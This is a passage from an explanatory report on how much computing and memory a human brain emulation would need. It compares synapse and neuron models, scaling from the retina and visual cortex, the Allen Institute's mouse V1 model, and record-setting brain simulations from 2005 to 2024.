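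Real synapses also change with use. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each synapse has a limited stock of resources that spikes deplete and that recovers over time. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a single fixed weight per synapse was very likely too simple, and that a few changing quantities would reproduce most of what experimenters see.

The amount of computing required depends largely on how often the program does these calculations. Suppose two programs simulate the same biology in a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses. The first updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, so it does 10¹⁸ updates per second. The second updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, so if each neuron fires once a second, it does 10¹⁴ updates per second.

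In simple models, a program can skip the idle periods between spikes because it can calculate exactly how far a quantity has decayed since the last spike. This reduces the computing required by a factor of 1 / (firing rate × time step). With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds and AI Impacts' firing rates of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the factor is between 5,000 and 100,000.

Sources disagree about how much event-driven simulation helps. Zanichelli and colleagues say it reduces the computing for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that the two methods are "about equally fast". The roadmap's formulas explain why. With the costs of handling an event combined into one term, they are:

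- Time-stepped: a × N / dt + b × F × N × p
- Event-driven: c × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron, F the firing rate and dt the time step. The computation needed is a to update a neuron, b to pass a spike across a synapse and c to handle an event. Sandberg and Bostrom used a firing rate of one per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and a step of 0.1 milliseconds. Each neuron therefore goes through 10,000 time steps and receives 10,000 spikes per second, so updating it only when a spike arrives saves almost no computation.

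In these formulas, even the time-stepped program updates a synapse only when a spike crosses it. Zanichelli and colleagues instead compare event-driven simulation with a program that updates every synapse at every time step. Nearly all the saving in computation comes from skipping idle synapses, which a program can do while still updating neurons at regular time steps. This helps with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which change continuously and are hard to make event-driven. In Zanichelli and colleagues' more detailed scenario, the program still updates neurons at regular time steps, and the total computation falls by several orders of magnitude.

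Event-driven updating saves less computation in densely connected networks that fire a lot, because keeping track of all the events takes a lot of computation too. It also leaves memory needs unchanged, since the program still has to store every synapse.

A first emulation that updated idle synapses would waste a great deal of hardware. Its builders would probably know to avoid this, because event-driven updating, which skips idle synapses, was already established when the roadmap came out. But they might lack good software for it. Zanichelli and colleagues found that few programs that run on graphics processors support event-driven operations yet.

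### The 2025 scenarios

Zanichelli and colleagues considered two scenarios for running a brain. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose current rises and fades. The more complex one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. They found that, without event-driven updating, modern graphics processors could run a worm or fly brain, a mouse brain would need a small cluster of them, and a human brain would need a very large cluster, within the size range of the biggest AI systems.

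The estimates for the mouse are 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. The FLOP/s figure appears to assume event-driven synapses, which are updated only when a spike arrives. At four bytes per stored quantity, 15 kilobytes is enough for a few thousand synapses, and updating 3,000 synapses 10,000 times a second would take at least 30 million operations per second, well above the estimate.

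If simulating a human neuron needs as much computing and memory as simulating a mouse neuron, 86 billion of them would need 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Combining the roadmap's 8 bytes per synapse with AI Impacts' synapse count gives almost the same memory, 1.4 to 2.6 petabytes. Both estimates could be a few times too high or too low. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study in which primate neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than mouse neurons, which would lower the estimate based on mouse neurons, while modeling synapses in more detail would raise both.

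The supercomputer El Capitan, with 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, could in theory run such a model in real time, but in practice its processors would spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Communication is easy to overlook in these estimates. In the workshop talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) suggests that a circuit-level emulation may need less computing than people assume, but that connectivity is a significant challenge. Andregg puts networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. Giving every human neuron its own number takes 37 bits, so if each neuron fires once a second and the machine sends each spike to one place, the traffic is about 3,200 gigabits per second and the equipment costs about $32,000. But a neuron's targets may be spread over many processors, and sending each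 spike separately to 1,000 of them would raise the cost to $32 million. Even that equipment would not guarantee that the emulation runs in real time, because messages also have to arrive quickly.

Neither scenario includes the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation without any synaptic change would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia". Zanichelli and colleagues also omit glia and neuromodulators, and warn that very realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments. These omissions make the totals too low, but perhaps not by much. Carlsmith finds it plausible that ordinary signalling and learning account for most of the computing, and that glia, neuromodulators and other forms of signalling add comparatively little.

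The estimates also exclude the computing needed to fit the model, which is the process of adjusting its unknown quantities until it behaves like the recorded brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable figures for this. In machine learning, the equivalent step can take far more computing than running the finished system. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. If brain models are similar, a project could need a larger computer to fit the model than to run the emulation.

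### How much does one neuron compute?

Whether point neurons are enough depends partly on what happens in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its synapses. David Beniaguev and colleagues tested this by measuring how large an artificial neural network had to be to imitate a single cortical neuron, using a method described in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They fed many patterns of input to the dendrites of a detailed compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the cortex, and recorded the model's voltage and spikes at millisecond resolution. Then they trained artificial networks on these records until one closely matched the model's output.

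The result was a deep network, with several layers of units between input and output. Most of the complexity seems to come from NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only when a chemical signal arrives and the voltage is already raised, so neighbouring synapses can strengthen one another's effects. When the researchers used only AMPA receptors, which lack this dependence on voltage, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, even though the neuron model kept its full branching shape and other voltage-dependent channels.

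This is good evidence that a point neuron leaves something out, but weaker evidence about how much computing an emulation needs. The network is one way to imitate the cell, and another may need less computing. It also imitates a computer model of the cell, so any mistakes in that model carry over.

Critics can also reply that a brain doesn't need every neuron to respond exactly as the detailed model does. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell matters to what the brain can do only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others. This rules out a lot of internal chemistry, but the experiment is still relevant because the network learned to predict spikes, which are signals that neurons send to each other.

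The required precision is more open to doubt. Sandberg and Bostrom found the evidence incomplete on whether exact spike timing is essential. If neurons communicate mostly through their average firing rates, simulating each spike to the millisecond is unnecessary. Synapses are also unreliable. Carlsmith cites a textbook in which the chance that a spike triggers transmitter release at a given site ranges from less than 10% to more than 90%. A neuron that received the same incoming spikes twice would often respond differently, so an emulation only needs to keep its errors smaller than that natural variation.

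A review that Sandberg and Bostrom cite concluded that models with a few compartments can do most of the computation known to matter for particular tasks, with the possible exception of some nonlinear processing in dendrites. NMDA receptors produce that kind of processing, so the review does not settle the dispute over whether such models can reproduce their effects.

Carlsmith spoke to more than 30 experts, though he warned that the way he found them may have favoured low estimates. He thought that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s was plausibly enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These figures are for a system that can do what a human brain can do. An emulation of a particular person also has to preserve their memories and habits, and simplifying the dendrites might damage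 those without making the system less capable.

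## How does simulating the cells of vision compare with computing what they do?

Simulating the cells of the visual system can take thousands of times as much computing as running a program that does some of the same work. But programs that reproduce more of what the cells do need much more computing, and for the retina they may need as much as the simulation. The cleanest measurement comes from a model of mouse visual cortex that the Allen Institute in Seattle built at two levels of detail. The version with compartment neurons took nearly 8,000 times as much processor time as the version with point neurons, and both responded to moving patterns much as real mice do.

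Vision suits this comparison because engineers have spent decades writing computer vision programs, and because neuroscientists know fairly well what the first stage of vision is for. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a neuroscientist, says that researchers can state the retina's function fairly unambiguously, which is to turn light into neural signals, do some initial processing, and supply all of the brain's visual input. He is pessimistic about defining the functions of other small brain regions this clearly, because they are so heavily interconnected that a signal injected into one turns up in many others.

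### Moravec's calculation

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons. It sends its output to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes* puts the retina's input at roughly 100 megabytes per second and its output at roughly 1 megabyte per second, so the retina does a great deal of processing before anything reaches the brain.

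Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treated each ganglion cell as reporting on one patch of the image, where it signals differences in light over space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in similar video, and the retina seemed to process about ten images per second. The rest is multiplication:

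- One image: 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 10⁸ instructions
- One second of vision: 10⁸ instructions × 10 images = 10⁹ instructions
- The whole brain, about 100,000 times as large as the retina: 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

He described the result as the power of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic the brain's behaviour.

Simulating the retina's cells as 100 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons would take 4 × 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, based on the previous section's figure of 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for each neuron. That is 400 to 4,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. With single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, the ratio would be about 120,000. These ratios are crude because they leave out synapses and because most retinal cells signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so a model designed around spikes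 suits them badly.

In the essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec accepts that representing each neuron explicitly would increase the computing, "maybe a lot", but points out that nobody would have to find the shortcuts. He argues that, with enough hardware, anyone who had good neuron models and a wiring diagram could build the network and run it without understanding how it works. Programs that work at a larger scale than edge detectors might need even less computing, but they would be harder to devise.

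Simulating a computer chip's transistors can take far more computation than the chip itself performs. Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor from early home computers. The original chip ran at about 1 megahertz. The simulated one ran at about 1 kilohertz on a machine with a clock speed of about 1 gigahertz, so simulating the transistors was roughly a million times less efficient than using the chip. Carlsmith also imagines someone who doesn't understand a V100 graphics processor and allows one operation per transistor per clock tick. That person would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a chip that delivers about 10¹⁴.

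Engineers designed those transistors to perform simple arithmetic together, and groups of neurons may not compute anything so simple. Some evidence suggests that they do, at least locally. The same report cites a finding that about ten variables are enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Meister suspects that the brain uses many neurons for one variable because a single neuron is too noisy to represent it reliably, and a digital computer doesn't have that problem. This fits the assumption that a short computation could replace a thousand neurons, although describing a group's activity with ten variables is easier than computing their values from moment to moment.

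### What an edge detector leaves out

The retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object is going and signal that an expected flash is missing. It adjusts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, and it suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Ten images per second may also be too few. The Open Philanthropy report notes, citing Moravec's own 1988 book, that people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Running the program at that rate would raise the estimate only fivefold, but including the missing functions could raise it by much more.

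Newer functional models are designed to predict the spikes that ganglion cells send to the brain, regardless of what those spikes represent. The Open Philanthropy report examines two such models, both trained on recordings of cells responding to natural scenes.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image. Their 2019 version had three layers, and its predictions for salamander cells correlated with the recordings at more than 0.7. The retina's reliability was 0.8, which left little room for improvement on the scenes tested. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. It captured around 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells.

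A trained network can also do things that nobody programmed into it and that an edge detector cannot do, such as respond to reversing motion and missing flashes. According to *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, researchers who analyzed the components of a convolutional model of the retina could explain how these responses emerge from simpler computations in the retina's circuits.

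The convolutional network takes about 20 billion operations to predict one ganglion cell's output for one second. Nearly all of those operations are in the image-processing layers, which many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 22.4 billion operations, or about 10⁷ per cell. Carlsmith puts the recurrent network at about 10⁸ per cell. For a million ganglion cells, the convolutional network would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s and the recurrent network about 10¹⁴, which are 10,000 and 100,000 times as much as the edge and motion detectors need.

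On these figures, the functional model would also need a bigger computer than a simulation of the retina as simple point neurons, which would take 4 × 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

That result is odd, and there are reasons to doubt it. Nobody designed the networks to use as little computing as possible, and Carlsmith, in his Open Philanthropy report, considers the scaling to a whole retina very uncertain. If only 15 cells shared the image-processing layers, each cell would need more than a hundred times as much computing. The point-neuron figure is just the number of neurons multiplied by the operations for each, and a retina simulated that way might not send the right signals.

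The networks are still incomplete. They take black-and-white images of at most 50 × 50 pixels, have been shown only a narrow range of scenes, and don't adapt to changing light, though one expert told Carlsmith that adaptation would add little computing. Retinal implants don't answer the question either, because their main difficulty is connecting to the right fibres in the optic nerve.

If a robot needs to find edges, simulating retinal cells would take hundreds or thousands of times as much hardware as necessary. But an emulated person's visual cortex would need the spikes that the original eye used to send, and there is no good evidence yet that producing them without simulating the cells would save much hardware.

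### From the retina to the whole brain

The estimate for the whole brain also depends on how one scales up from the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

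This switch assigns far more computation to a brain neuron than to a retinal one. At 10⁹ instructions per second for 100 million neurons, a retinal neuron gets 10 instructions per second, compared with 1,000 for an average brain neuron. The brain neuron gets more because the brain has a hundred times as much volume per neuron. Larger neurons probably do more, since they tend to have more synapses, but the brain's volume also includes the white matter, which has few synapses.

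Even the ratio of sizes is unclear. Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report gives two estimates of the retina's weight, 0.02 grams and 0.4 grams, and a heavier retina means a smaller multiplier. The report works out what each way of scaling would imply for a whole brain:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From edge and motion detection (calculations per second) | From the two neural networks (FLOP/s) |
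|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Scaling from the retina to the whole brain by synapse count seems the most defensible, because most of the brain's signalling passes through synapses. Neuron count is the weakest basis, because most neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which have few synapses. The retina has about a billion synapses, according to an estimate whose source Carlsmith couldn't trace. Dividing AI Impacts' estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses for the whole brain by that number gives a multiplier of 180,000 to 320,000, which raises Moravec's estimate from 10¹⁴ to between 2 and 3 × 10¹⁴. His original figure therefore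 holds up fairly well if edge and motion detection is a good enough account of what the retina does.

If it isn't, the choice of multiplier is a secondary problem, because the multipliers in the table differ by a factor of 1,000 at most, whereas replacing edge detection with spike prediction raises every estimate by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The retina is also more specialised than the rest of the brain and changes less with experience. No multiplier can correct for these differences, so the retina may be a poor guide to regions that learn.

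### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, extends the comparison to the visual cortex, which receives the retina's signals through the thalamus. In what he calls the functional method, he takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, finds how much computation that requires, and scales the figure up to the whole brain.

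His example is EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts colour pictures into 1,000 categories and needs about 10⁹ operations for each picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, so a matching rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Getting from there to a whole brain requires two further numbers:

whole-brain FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ × (extra computing needed to match people) / (share of the brain's capacity that does this task)

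In the middle case, he supposes that the network would need 100 times as much computing to recognise images as well as people do, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and the formula gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. More generous and cautious guesses widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

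Carlsmith calls the two numbers "very made-up". The image classifiers of 2020 were about as accurate as people on their own test images, but they failed on altered images that people find easy. They also processed smaller images than the visual cortex does and sorted them into fewer categories than people can. The visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, so no one can say how much of it is used to recognise objects at any moment. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than ones based on neurons and synapses, and treats them as weak evidence that his overall range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

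The same guesses also give an estimate of overhead. In the middle case, the work of the whole visual cortex takes 10¹² / 1%, or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Simulating 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire units would take 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s before counting synapses, so the functional model offers no clear saving. In the generous case, the work takes 10¹¹ / 10%, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and the simulation would need 3 to 300 times as much computing as the functional model. But this estimate is close to circular, because the choice of the two guesses determines the overhead.

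### One patch of mouse cortex at two levels of detail

A better test would keep the brain tissue the same and change only the level of detail. Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute came close in 2020, when they modeled the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, in two versions with different levels of detail. The model has about 230,000 neurons of 17 classes and covers all the layers of the cortex. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other, in the same position and with the same inputs and outputs.

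In the more detailed version, about 50,000 neurons in the middle of the patch are compartment models. The ring around them consists of point neurons, included mainly to stop the edge of the patch from distorting activity in the middle. In the simpler version, every cell is a point neuron, modeled in somewhat more detail than in the basic leaky integrate-and-fire model.

Both versions are already hybrids, in which a functional model of early vision feeds a cell-by-cell model of the cortex. Neither simulates the eye, and a bank of 17,400 filters replaces the relay in the thalamus. Each filter turns a movie into a firing rate, which the software uses to generate random spikes to send to the cortex. The builders adjusted the filters to match recordings from 14 types of real cell.

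Dai, Gratiy and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, give timings for both:

- Compartment neurons in the middle: 384 processor cores took slightly over an hour to simulate one second, or about 1.4 million core-seconds
- Point neurons throughout: one core took about three minutes to simulate one second, or 180 core-seconds

The detailed version used about 7,700 times as much processor time, measured as the number of cores multiplied by the running time. This measure is reasonable here because doubling the number of cores roughly halved the running time.

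That ratio understates the difference between compartment neurons and point neurons, because most cells in the detailed version were also point neurons. If the 50,000 compartment neurons accounted for nearly all the processor time, each took about 28 core-seconds per simulated second. A point neuron took less than a thousandth of a core-second, so the ratio per neuron is about 35,000.

Counting operations gives a similar answer. Dai and colleagues report that each excitatory neuron in an earlier Allen Institute model of one layer of V1 had 264 compartments. At 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, such a neuron needs 8,000 to 79,000 times as much arithmetic as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores synapses and assumes Hodgkin-Huxley channels in every compartment. The two versions of the V1 model also ran on different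 simulation programs, NEURON and NEST, which may not be equally efficient.

Dai and colleagues tuned both versions of the model on half a second of grey screen and half a second of moving stripes. They then showed the models stripes moving in eight directions, for 2.5 seconds at a time with ten repeats, and compared the results with recordings from awake mice. Both versions had realistic firing rates across the layers and classes of cell, and realistic direction selectivity, which is how strongly a cell prefers one direction of movement over others. The team claims no advantage on either measure for the detailed version, despite its extra computing.

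The test couldn't check the models' predictions for two of the main classes of inhibitory cell, because the recordings couldn't show which cells were which. Firing rate and direction selectivity are also broad measures, so a simplification that preserves both may still change finer patterns of activity. This seems to have happened in the earlier one-layer model of 45,000 neurons. After extreme simplification, it still did satisfactorily on many measurements, but its numerical agreement with experiments got worse.

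Unlike the point-neuron version, the compartment version can also calculate the voltage outside the cells, because that voltage depends on where current enters and leaves along each dendrite. Electrodes in the brain pick up this voltage, so experimenters have another way to check the model. An emulation would need to calculate this voltage only if the electric fields influence the neurons in return, and Carlsmith, in a report for Open Philanthropy, rates the evidence that this influence matters as weak.

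If the first emulation used compartment neurons like these and a mature one used point neurons, unnecessary detail alone would create an overhead factor of about 35,000. The V1 model also shows how builders might avoid this. The Allen Institute drew both kinds of neuron from the same database and ran both on the same wiring, so researchers could find out that the point-neuron version was adequate by comparing it with recordings, without first getting the compartment version working. The builders of a human emulation could try the same thing if they had a test sensitive enough to show when a simplification had damaged the person.

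Researchers already seem content with the kind of model that needs less computation for many questions. Most users of the point-neuron version run it on a single core, according to Dai and colleagues. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* uses that version to study what happens when the movement an animal sees changes unexpectedly. Antolík, Cagnol and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, also built their model from spiking neurons, and it satisfies many anatomical and functional constraints.

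### Dropping the cells altogether

Dai and colleagues continued the simplification past the single neuron in a smaller network. They built a random network of 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory neurons from compartment models, then rebuilt it with point neurons. Finally, they reduced it to three nodes that stood for the excitatory cells, the inhibitory cells and the outside input. All three versions produced the same rhythm, with bursts of activity about 20 times per second.

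The three-node version had no individual neurons, so it couldn't show whether each cell fired regularly. The team had also adjusted the settings at each level until the rhythm appeared. The match therefore shows that a very coarse model can produce the rhythm, but not that it would have predicted the rhythm from the network's wiring.

Functional models of V1 instead learn directly from recordings. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* describes a network with two convolutional layers that predicts how fast neurons in a macaque's V1 fire in response to natural images. The network outperformed various other models, including simpler ones that can describe only the cells with the most straightforward responses. Its predictions were best for cells that were active and responded reliably.

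In one respect, the convolutional network is closer to emulating an individual animal than the Allen Institute's model is, because it predicts the responses of particular neurons recorded in a particular monkey. The Allen Institute's model is a composite, wired according to the average probability that one class of cell connects to another, so at best it can behave like a typical mouse.

The simulation is more useful for predicting the effects of changes inside the cortex. Dai and colleagues switched off each class of cell in the point-neuron version in turn and measured the effect on all the others. They also found that activating either excitatory or inhibitory cells in layer 6 made layer 4 less active. A functional model, which computes firing rates directly from images, has no inhibitory cells to activate. To predict the effect of a drug, an injury or a night's sleep, it would have to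 be trained separately on new recordings.

### Which ratios compare like with like

| Model | What it reproduces | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Edge and motion detection for a whole retina (Moravec) | Edges and movements at a million points, ten times per second | 10⁹ instructions per second |
| Retina as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons | Unknown, since this is only a calculation | 4 × 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
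| Convolutional network, scaled up to a whole retina | Salamander ganglion cells, with a correlation above 0.7 against a reliability of 0.8 | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Recurrent network, scaled up to a whole retina | Primate ganglion cells, with about 80% of the explainable variation | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| EfficientNet-B2 at ten images per second (Carlsmith) | Sorting of pictures into 1,000 categories | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s |
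| Mouse V1, compartment neurons in the middle (Dai and colleagues) | Realistic firing rates and direction selectivity, plus voltages outside the cells | 1.4 million core-seconds per simulated second |
| Mouse V1, point neurons throughout (Dai and colleagues) | Realistic firing rates and direction selectivity | 180 core-seconds per simulated second |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because the two versions share their wiring and visual input and were tested against the same recordings. Keeping compartments takes 7,700 times as much computation overall, or about 35,000 times as much per neuron, though point neurons do as well on the chosen tests. These ratios don't include any reduction from replacing groups of neurons with shortcuts, because both versions still simulate every cell.

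The retina rows cover the same organ but different tasks. The edge detector and the two networks differ by a factor of 10,000 or more largely because the networks have to predict spikes, so the difference shouldn't count as overhead. The classifier's row is the least comparable because sorting pictures is an unknown fraction of what the visual cortex does.

To measure how much computing shortcuts save, researchers would have to show the same movies to a functional network and a cell-by-cell simulation, compare both models' output with the activity of the same real neurons, and record how much computing each used. The test should include scenes unlike those in the training data, where a functional model is most likely to fail.

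## What hardware have the largest brain simulations used, and how fast did they run?

Two recent simulations have reached the human brain's 86 billion neurons, one on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) in 2024 and the other on 18,432 nodes (separate computers, each with its own processors and memory) of a Chinese supercomputer in 2026. Both used simplified neurons and statistical wiring, so neither is an emulation of anyone's brain. Older record-setting runs, at least one of which had more neurons, took from over a minute to 50 days to simulate one second of activity.

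The 2026 simulation sustained only about 1% of its machine's peak FLOP/s. If that is typical, a computer with just enough peak FLOP/s to run a brain model in real time would actually run it about a hundred times slower.

### Early record-setters

In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. According to acamedia.info's *Large brain simulations*, the model had the six layers of the cortex and 24 types of neuron with several compartments each, but its synapses could not learn. One simulated second took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. Storing 10¹⁵ synapses at even one byte each would take a petabyte, far more than such a small cluster could hold, so the program must have recomputed the connections each time it used them. The run served as a benchmark for the resources a model of this size needs.

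IBM's "cat-scale" simulation (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) used all of Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. It simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, with about 16 bytes of memory per synapse. KurzweilAI's *The cat is out of the bag* (2009) describes the neurons as "phenomenological", meaning that their equations imitate the pattern of spikes without modelling the ion channels behind it. The synapses could change through learning, and the wiring between the cortex and the thalamus followed experimental measurements.

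Published speeds for the IBM work differ, perhaps because the team ran more than one simulation. The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) gives a real-time factor of 83 for a model at 4.5% of the scale of the human cortex, but also reports that Dharmendra Modha, the project's leader, put the slowdown at 100 to 1,000. The same article projects that a human-scale cortex in real time would need 4 petabytes of memory and more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Scaling up the 2009 run gives nearly the same figures:

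- Memory: 144 terabytes / 4.5% = 3.2 petabytes
- Speed: 0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 83 / 4.5% = 0.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The machine could provide 0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the simulation did not use all of it. A projection from this figure assumes that the larger simulation would waste the same fraction of its machine's capacity as the smaller one did.

Henry Markram was building a much more detailed model of the cortex in Lausanne, and earlier in 2009 he had promised a simulated human brain within ten years. Furious about the comparison with a cat, he wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the announcement was a scam, and sent copies to reporters. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung describes the dispute in a book excerpt in Scientific American, *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Seung agrees that Markram's neurons, with hundreds of compartments each, were more realistic than Modha's.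 But he thinks the complaint cast doubt on Markram's project too, because anyone can solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. Markram had no clear test of success either, and he connected his neurons on the assumption that synapses form by chance wherever fibres touch.

IBM had a different goal from Markram's. Modha (2009), in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*, presented the simulation as a sign that a "cognitive computing chip" was feasible. According to an official quoted by Berkeley Lab, the run also helped to test the Dawn computer's hardware and software, because it used every node and all the memory.

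IBM's 2012 record simulation was even less like a biological brain. Engadget's *IBM supercomputer simulates 530 billion neurons and a whole lot of synapses* (2012) reports that it had 530 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Those counts work out to only about 190 synapses per neuron. Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012) gives 10 billion neurons instead, and explains that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had set the target of 100 trillion synapses. IBM's researchers said they had simulated a new computer architecture, not a realistic brain.

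In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. The network was a benchmark with random connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so it could not be compared with any particular brain. DV Hardware reports that the simulation used 82,944 processors and about a petabyte of memory, and took 40 minutes to simulate one second, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. Futurism's *For one second a supercomputer mimicked the human brain* gives a figure of 24 bytes per synapse, so the synapses account for only a quarter of that memory. The rest presumably held the tables that the program used to find the synapses.

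The K computer used about 200 million processor-seconds to simulate one second of activity, while Izhikevich's cluster used about 117 million for a network with almost a hundred times as many synapses. The synapses in the K computer's simulation could change with use, which adds work, and the two networks may have fired at different rates. The K computer also ran NEST, a general-purpose simulator that has to support many kinds of network, and a program written for one model can probably avoid much of the work this requires.

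Gizmodo's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity* puts the K computer's power draw at 9.89 megawatts. At that rate, the 40-minute run used about 24 billion joules to simulate one second of activity in a network with 2% of the brain's neurons. A real brain needs about 10 joules per second, based on Merkle's figure of about 10 usable watts.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor |
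|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 147,456 processors | 83 to 1,000 |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 100 trillion | Sequoia supercomputer | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |

### The 2024 simulation with 86 billion neurons

Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs in about 3,500 nodes. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) calls it the first study at this scale to include measured biological constraints and to aim at a cognitive task.

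Lu's neurons all followed the same simplified model. They averaged about 560 synapses each, and their total number of synapses is 15% to 27% of AI Impacts' estimate for a human brain. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that Lu's system does not store information about individual synapses. If so, it cannot record how learning has changed each synapse, which an emulation would need to do.

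The main engineering problem was traffic between the GPUs. Lu's team let GPUs in the same group exchange spikes directly, but sent messages between groups through a bridge node. This greatly reduced the number of overlapping routes through the network. Each node could also send, compute and receive partly at the same time, so it spent less time waiting for data.

Wang and Aimone praise the simulation's speed but give no real-time factor. They say that it used roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine, a computer that can do 10¹⁸ operations per second, and captured roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses. They conclude that today's largest computers are about the right size for modelling every synapse. But they use the high textbook figure of 10¹⁵ synapses. With AI Impacts' lower estimate, simulating every synapse would take four to seven times as much computing as Lu's team used,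 rather than ten times or more. Both figures are for a simulation running at the speed of Lu's, which may not have been real time.

Lu's team adjusted the model to match functional MRI, which measures brain activity through the oxygen level of the blood. They compared the brain at rest with the brain in action and examined responses during a visual task. Most of the other large runs had no such comparison with biology. But functional MRI combines the activity of many neurons, so very different networks could produce the same signal. Wang and Aimone say that such experiments can only show the brain "in broad strokes".

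### The JUPITER figure is a projection

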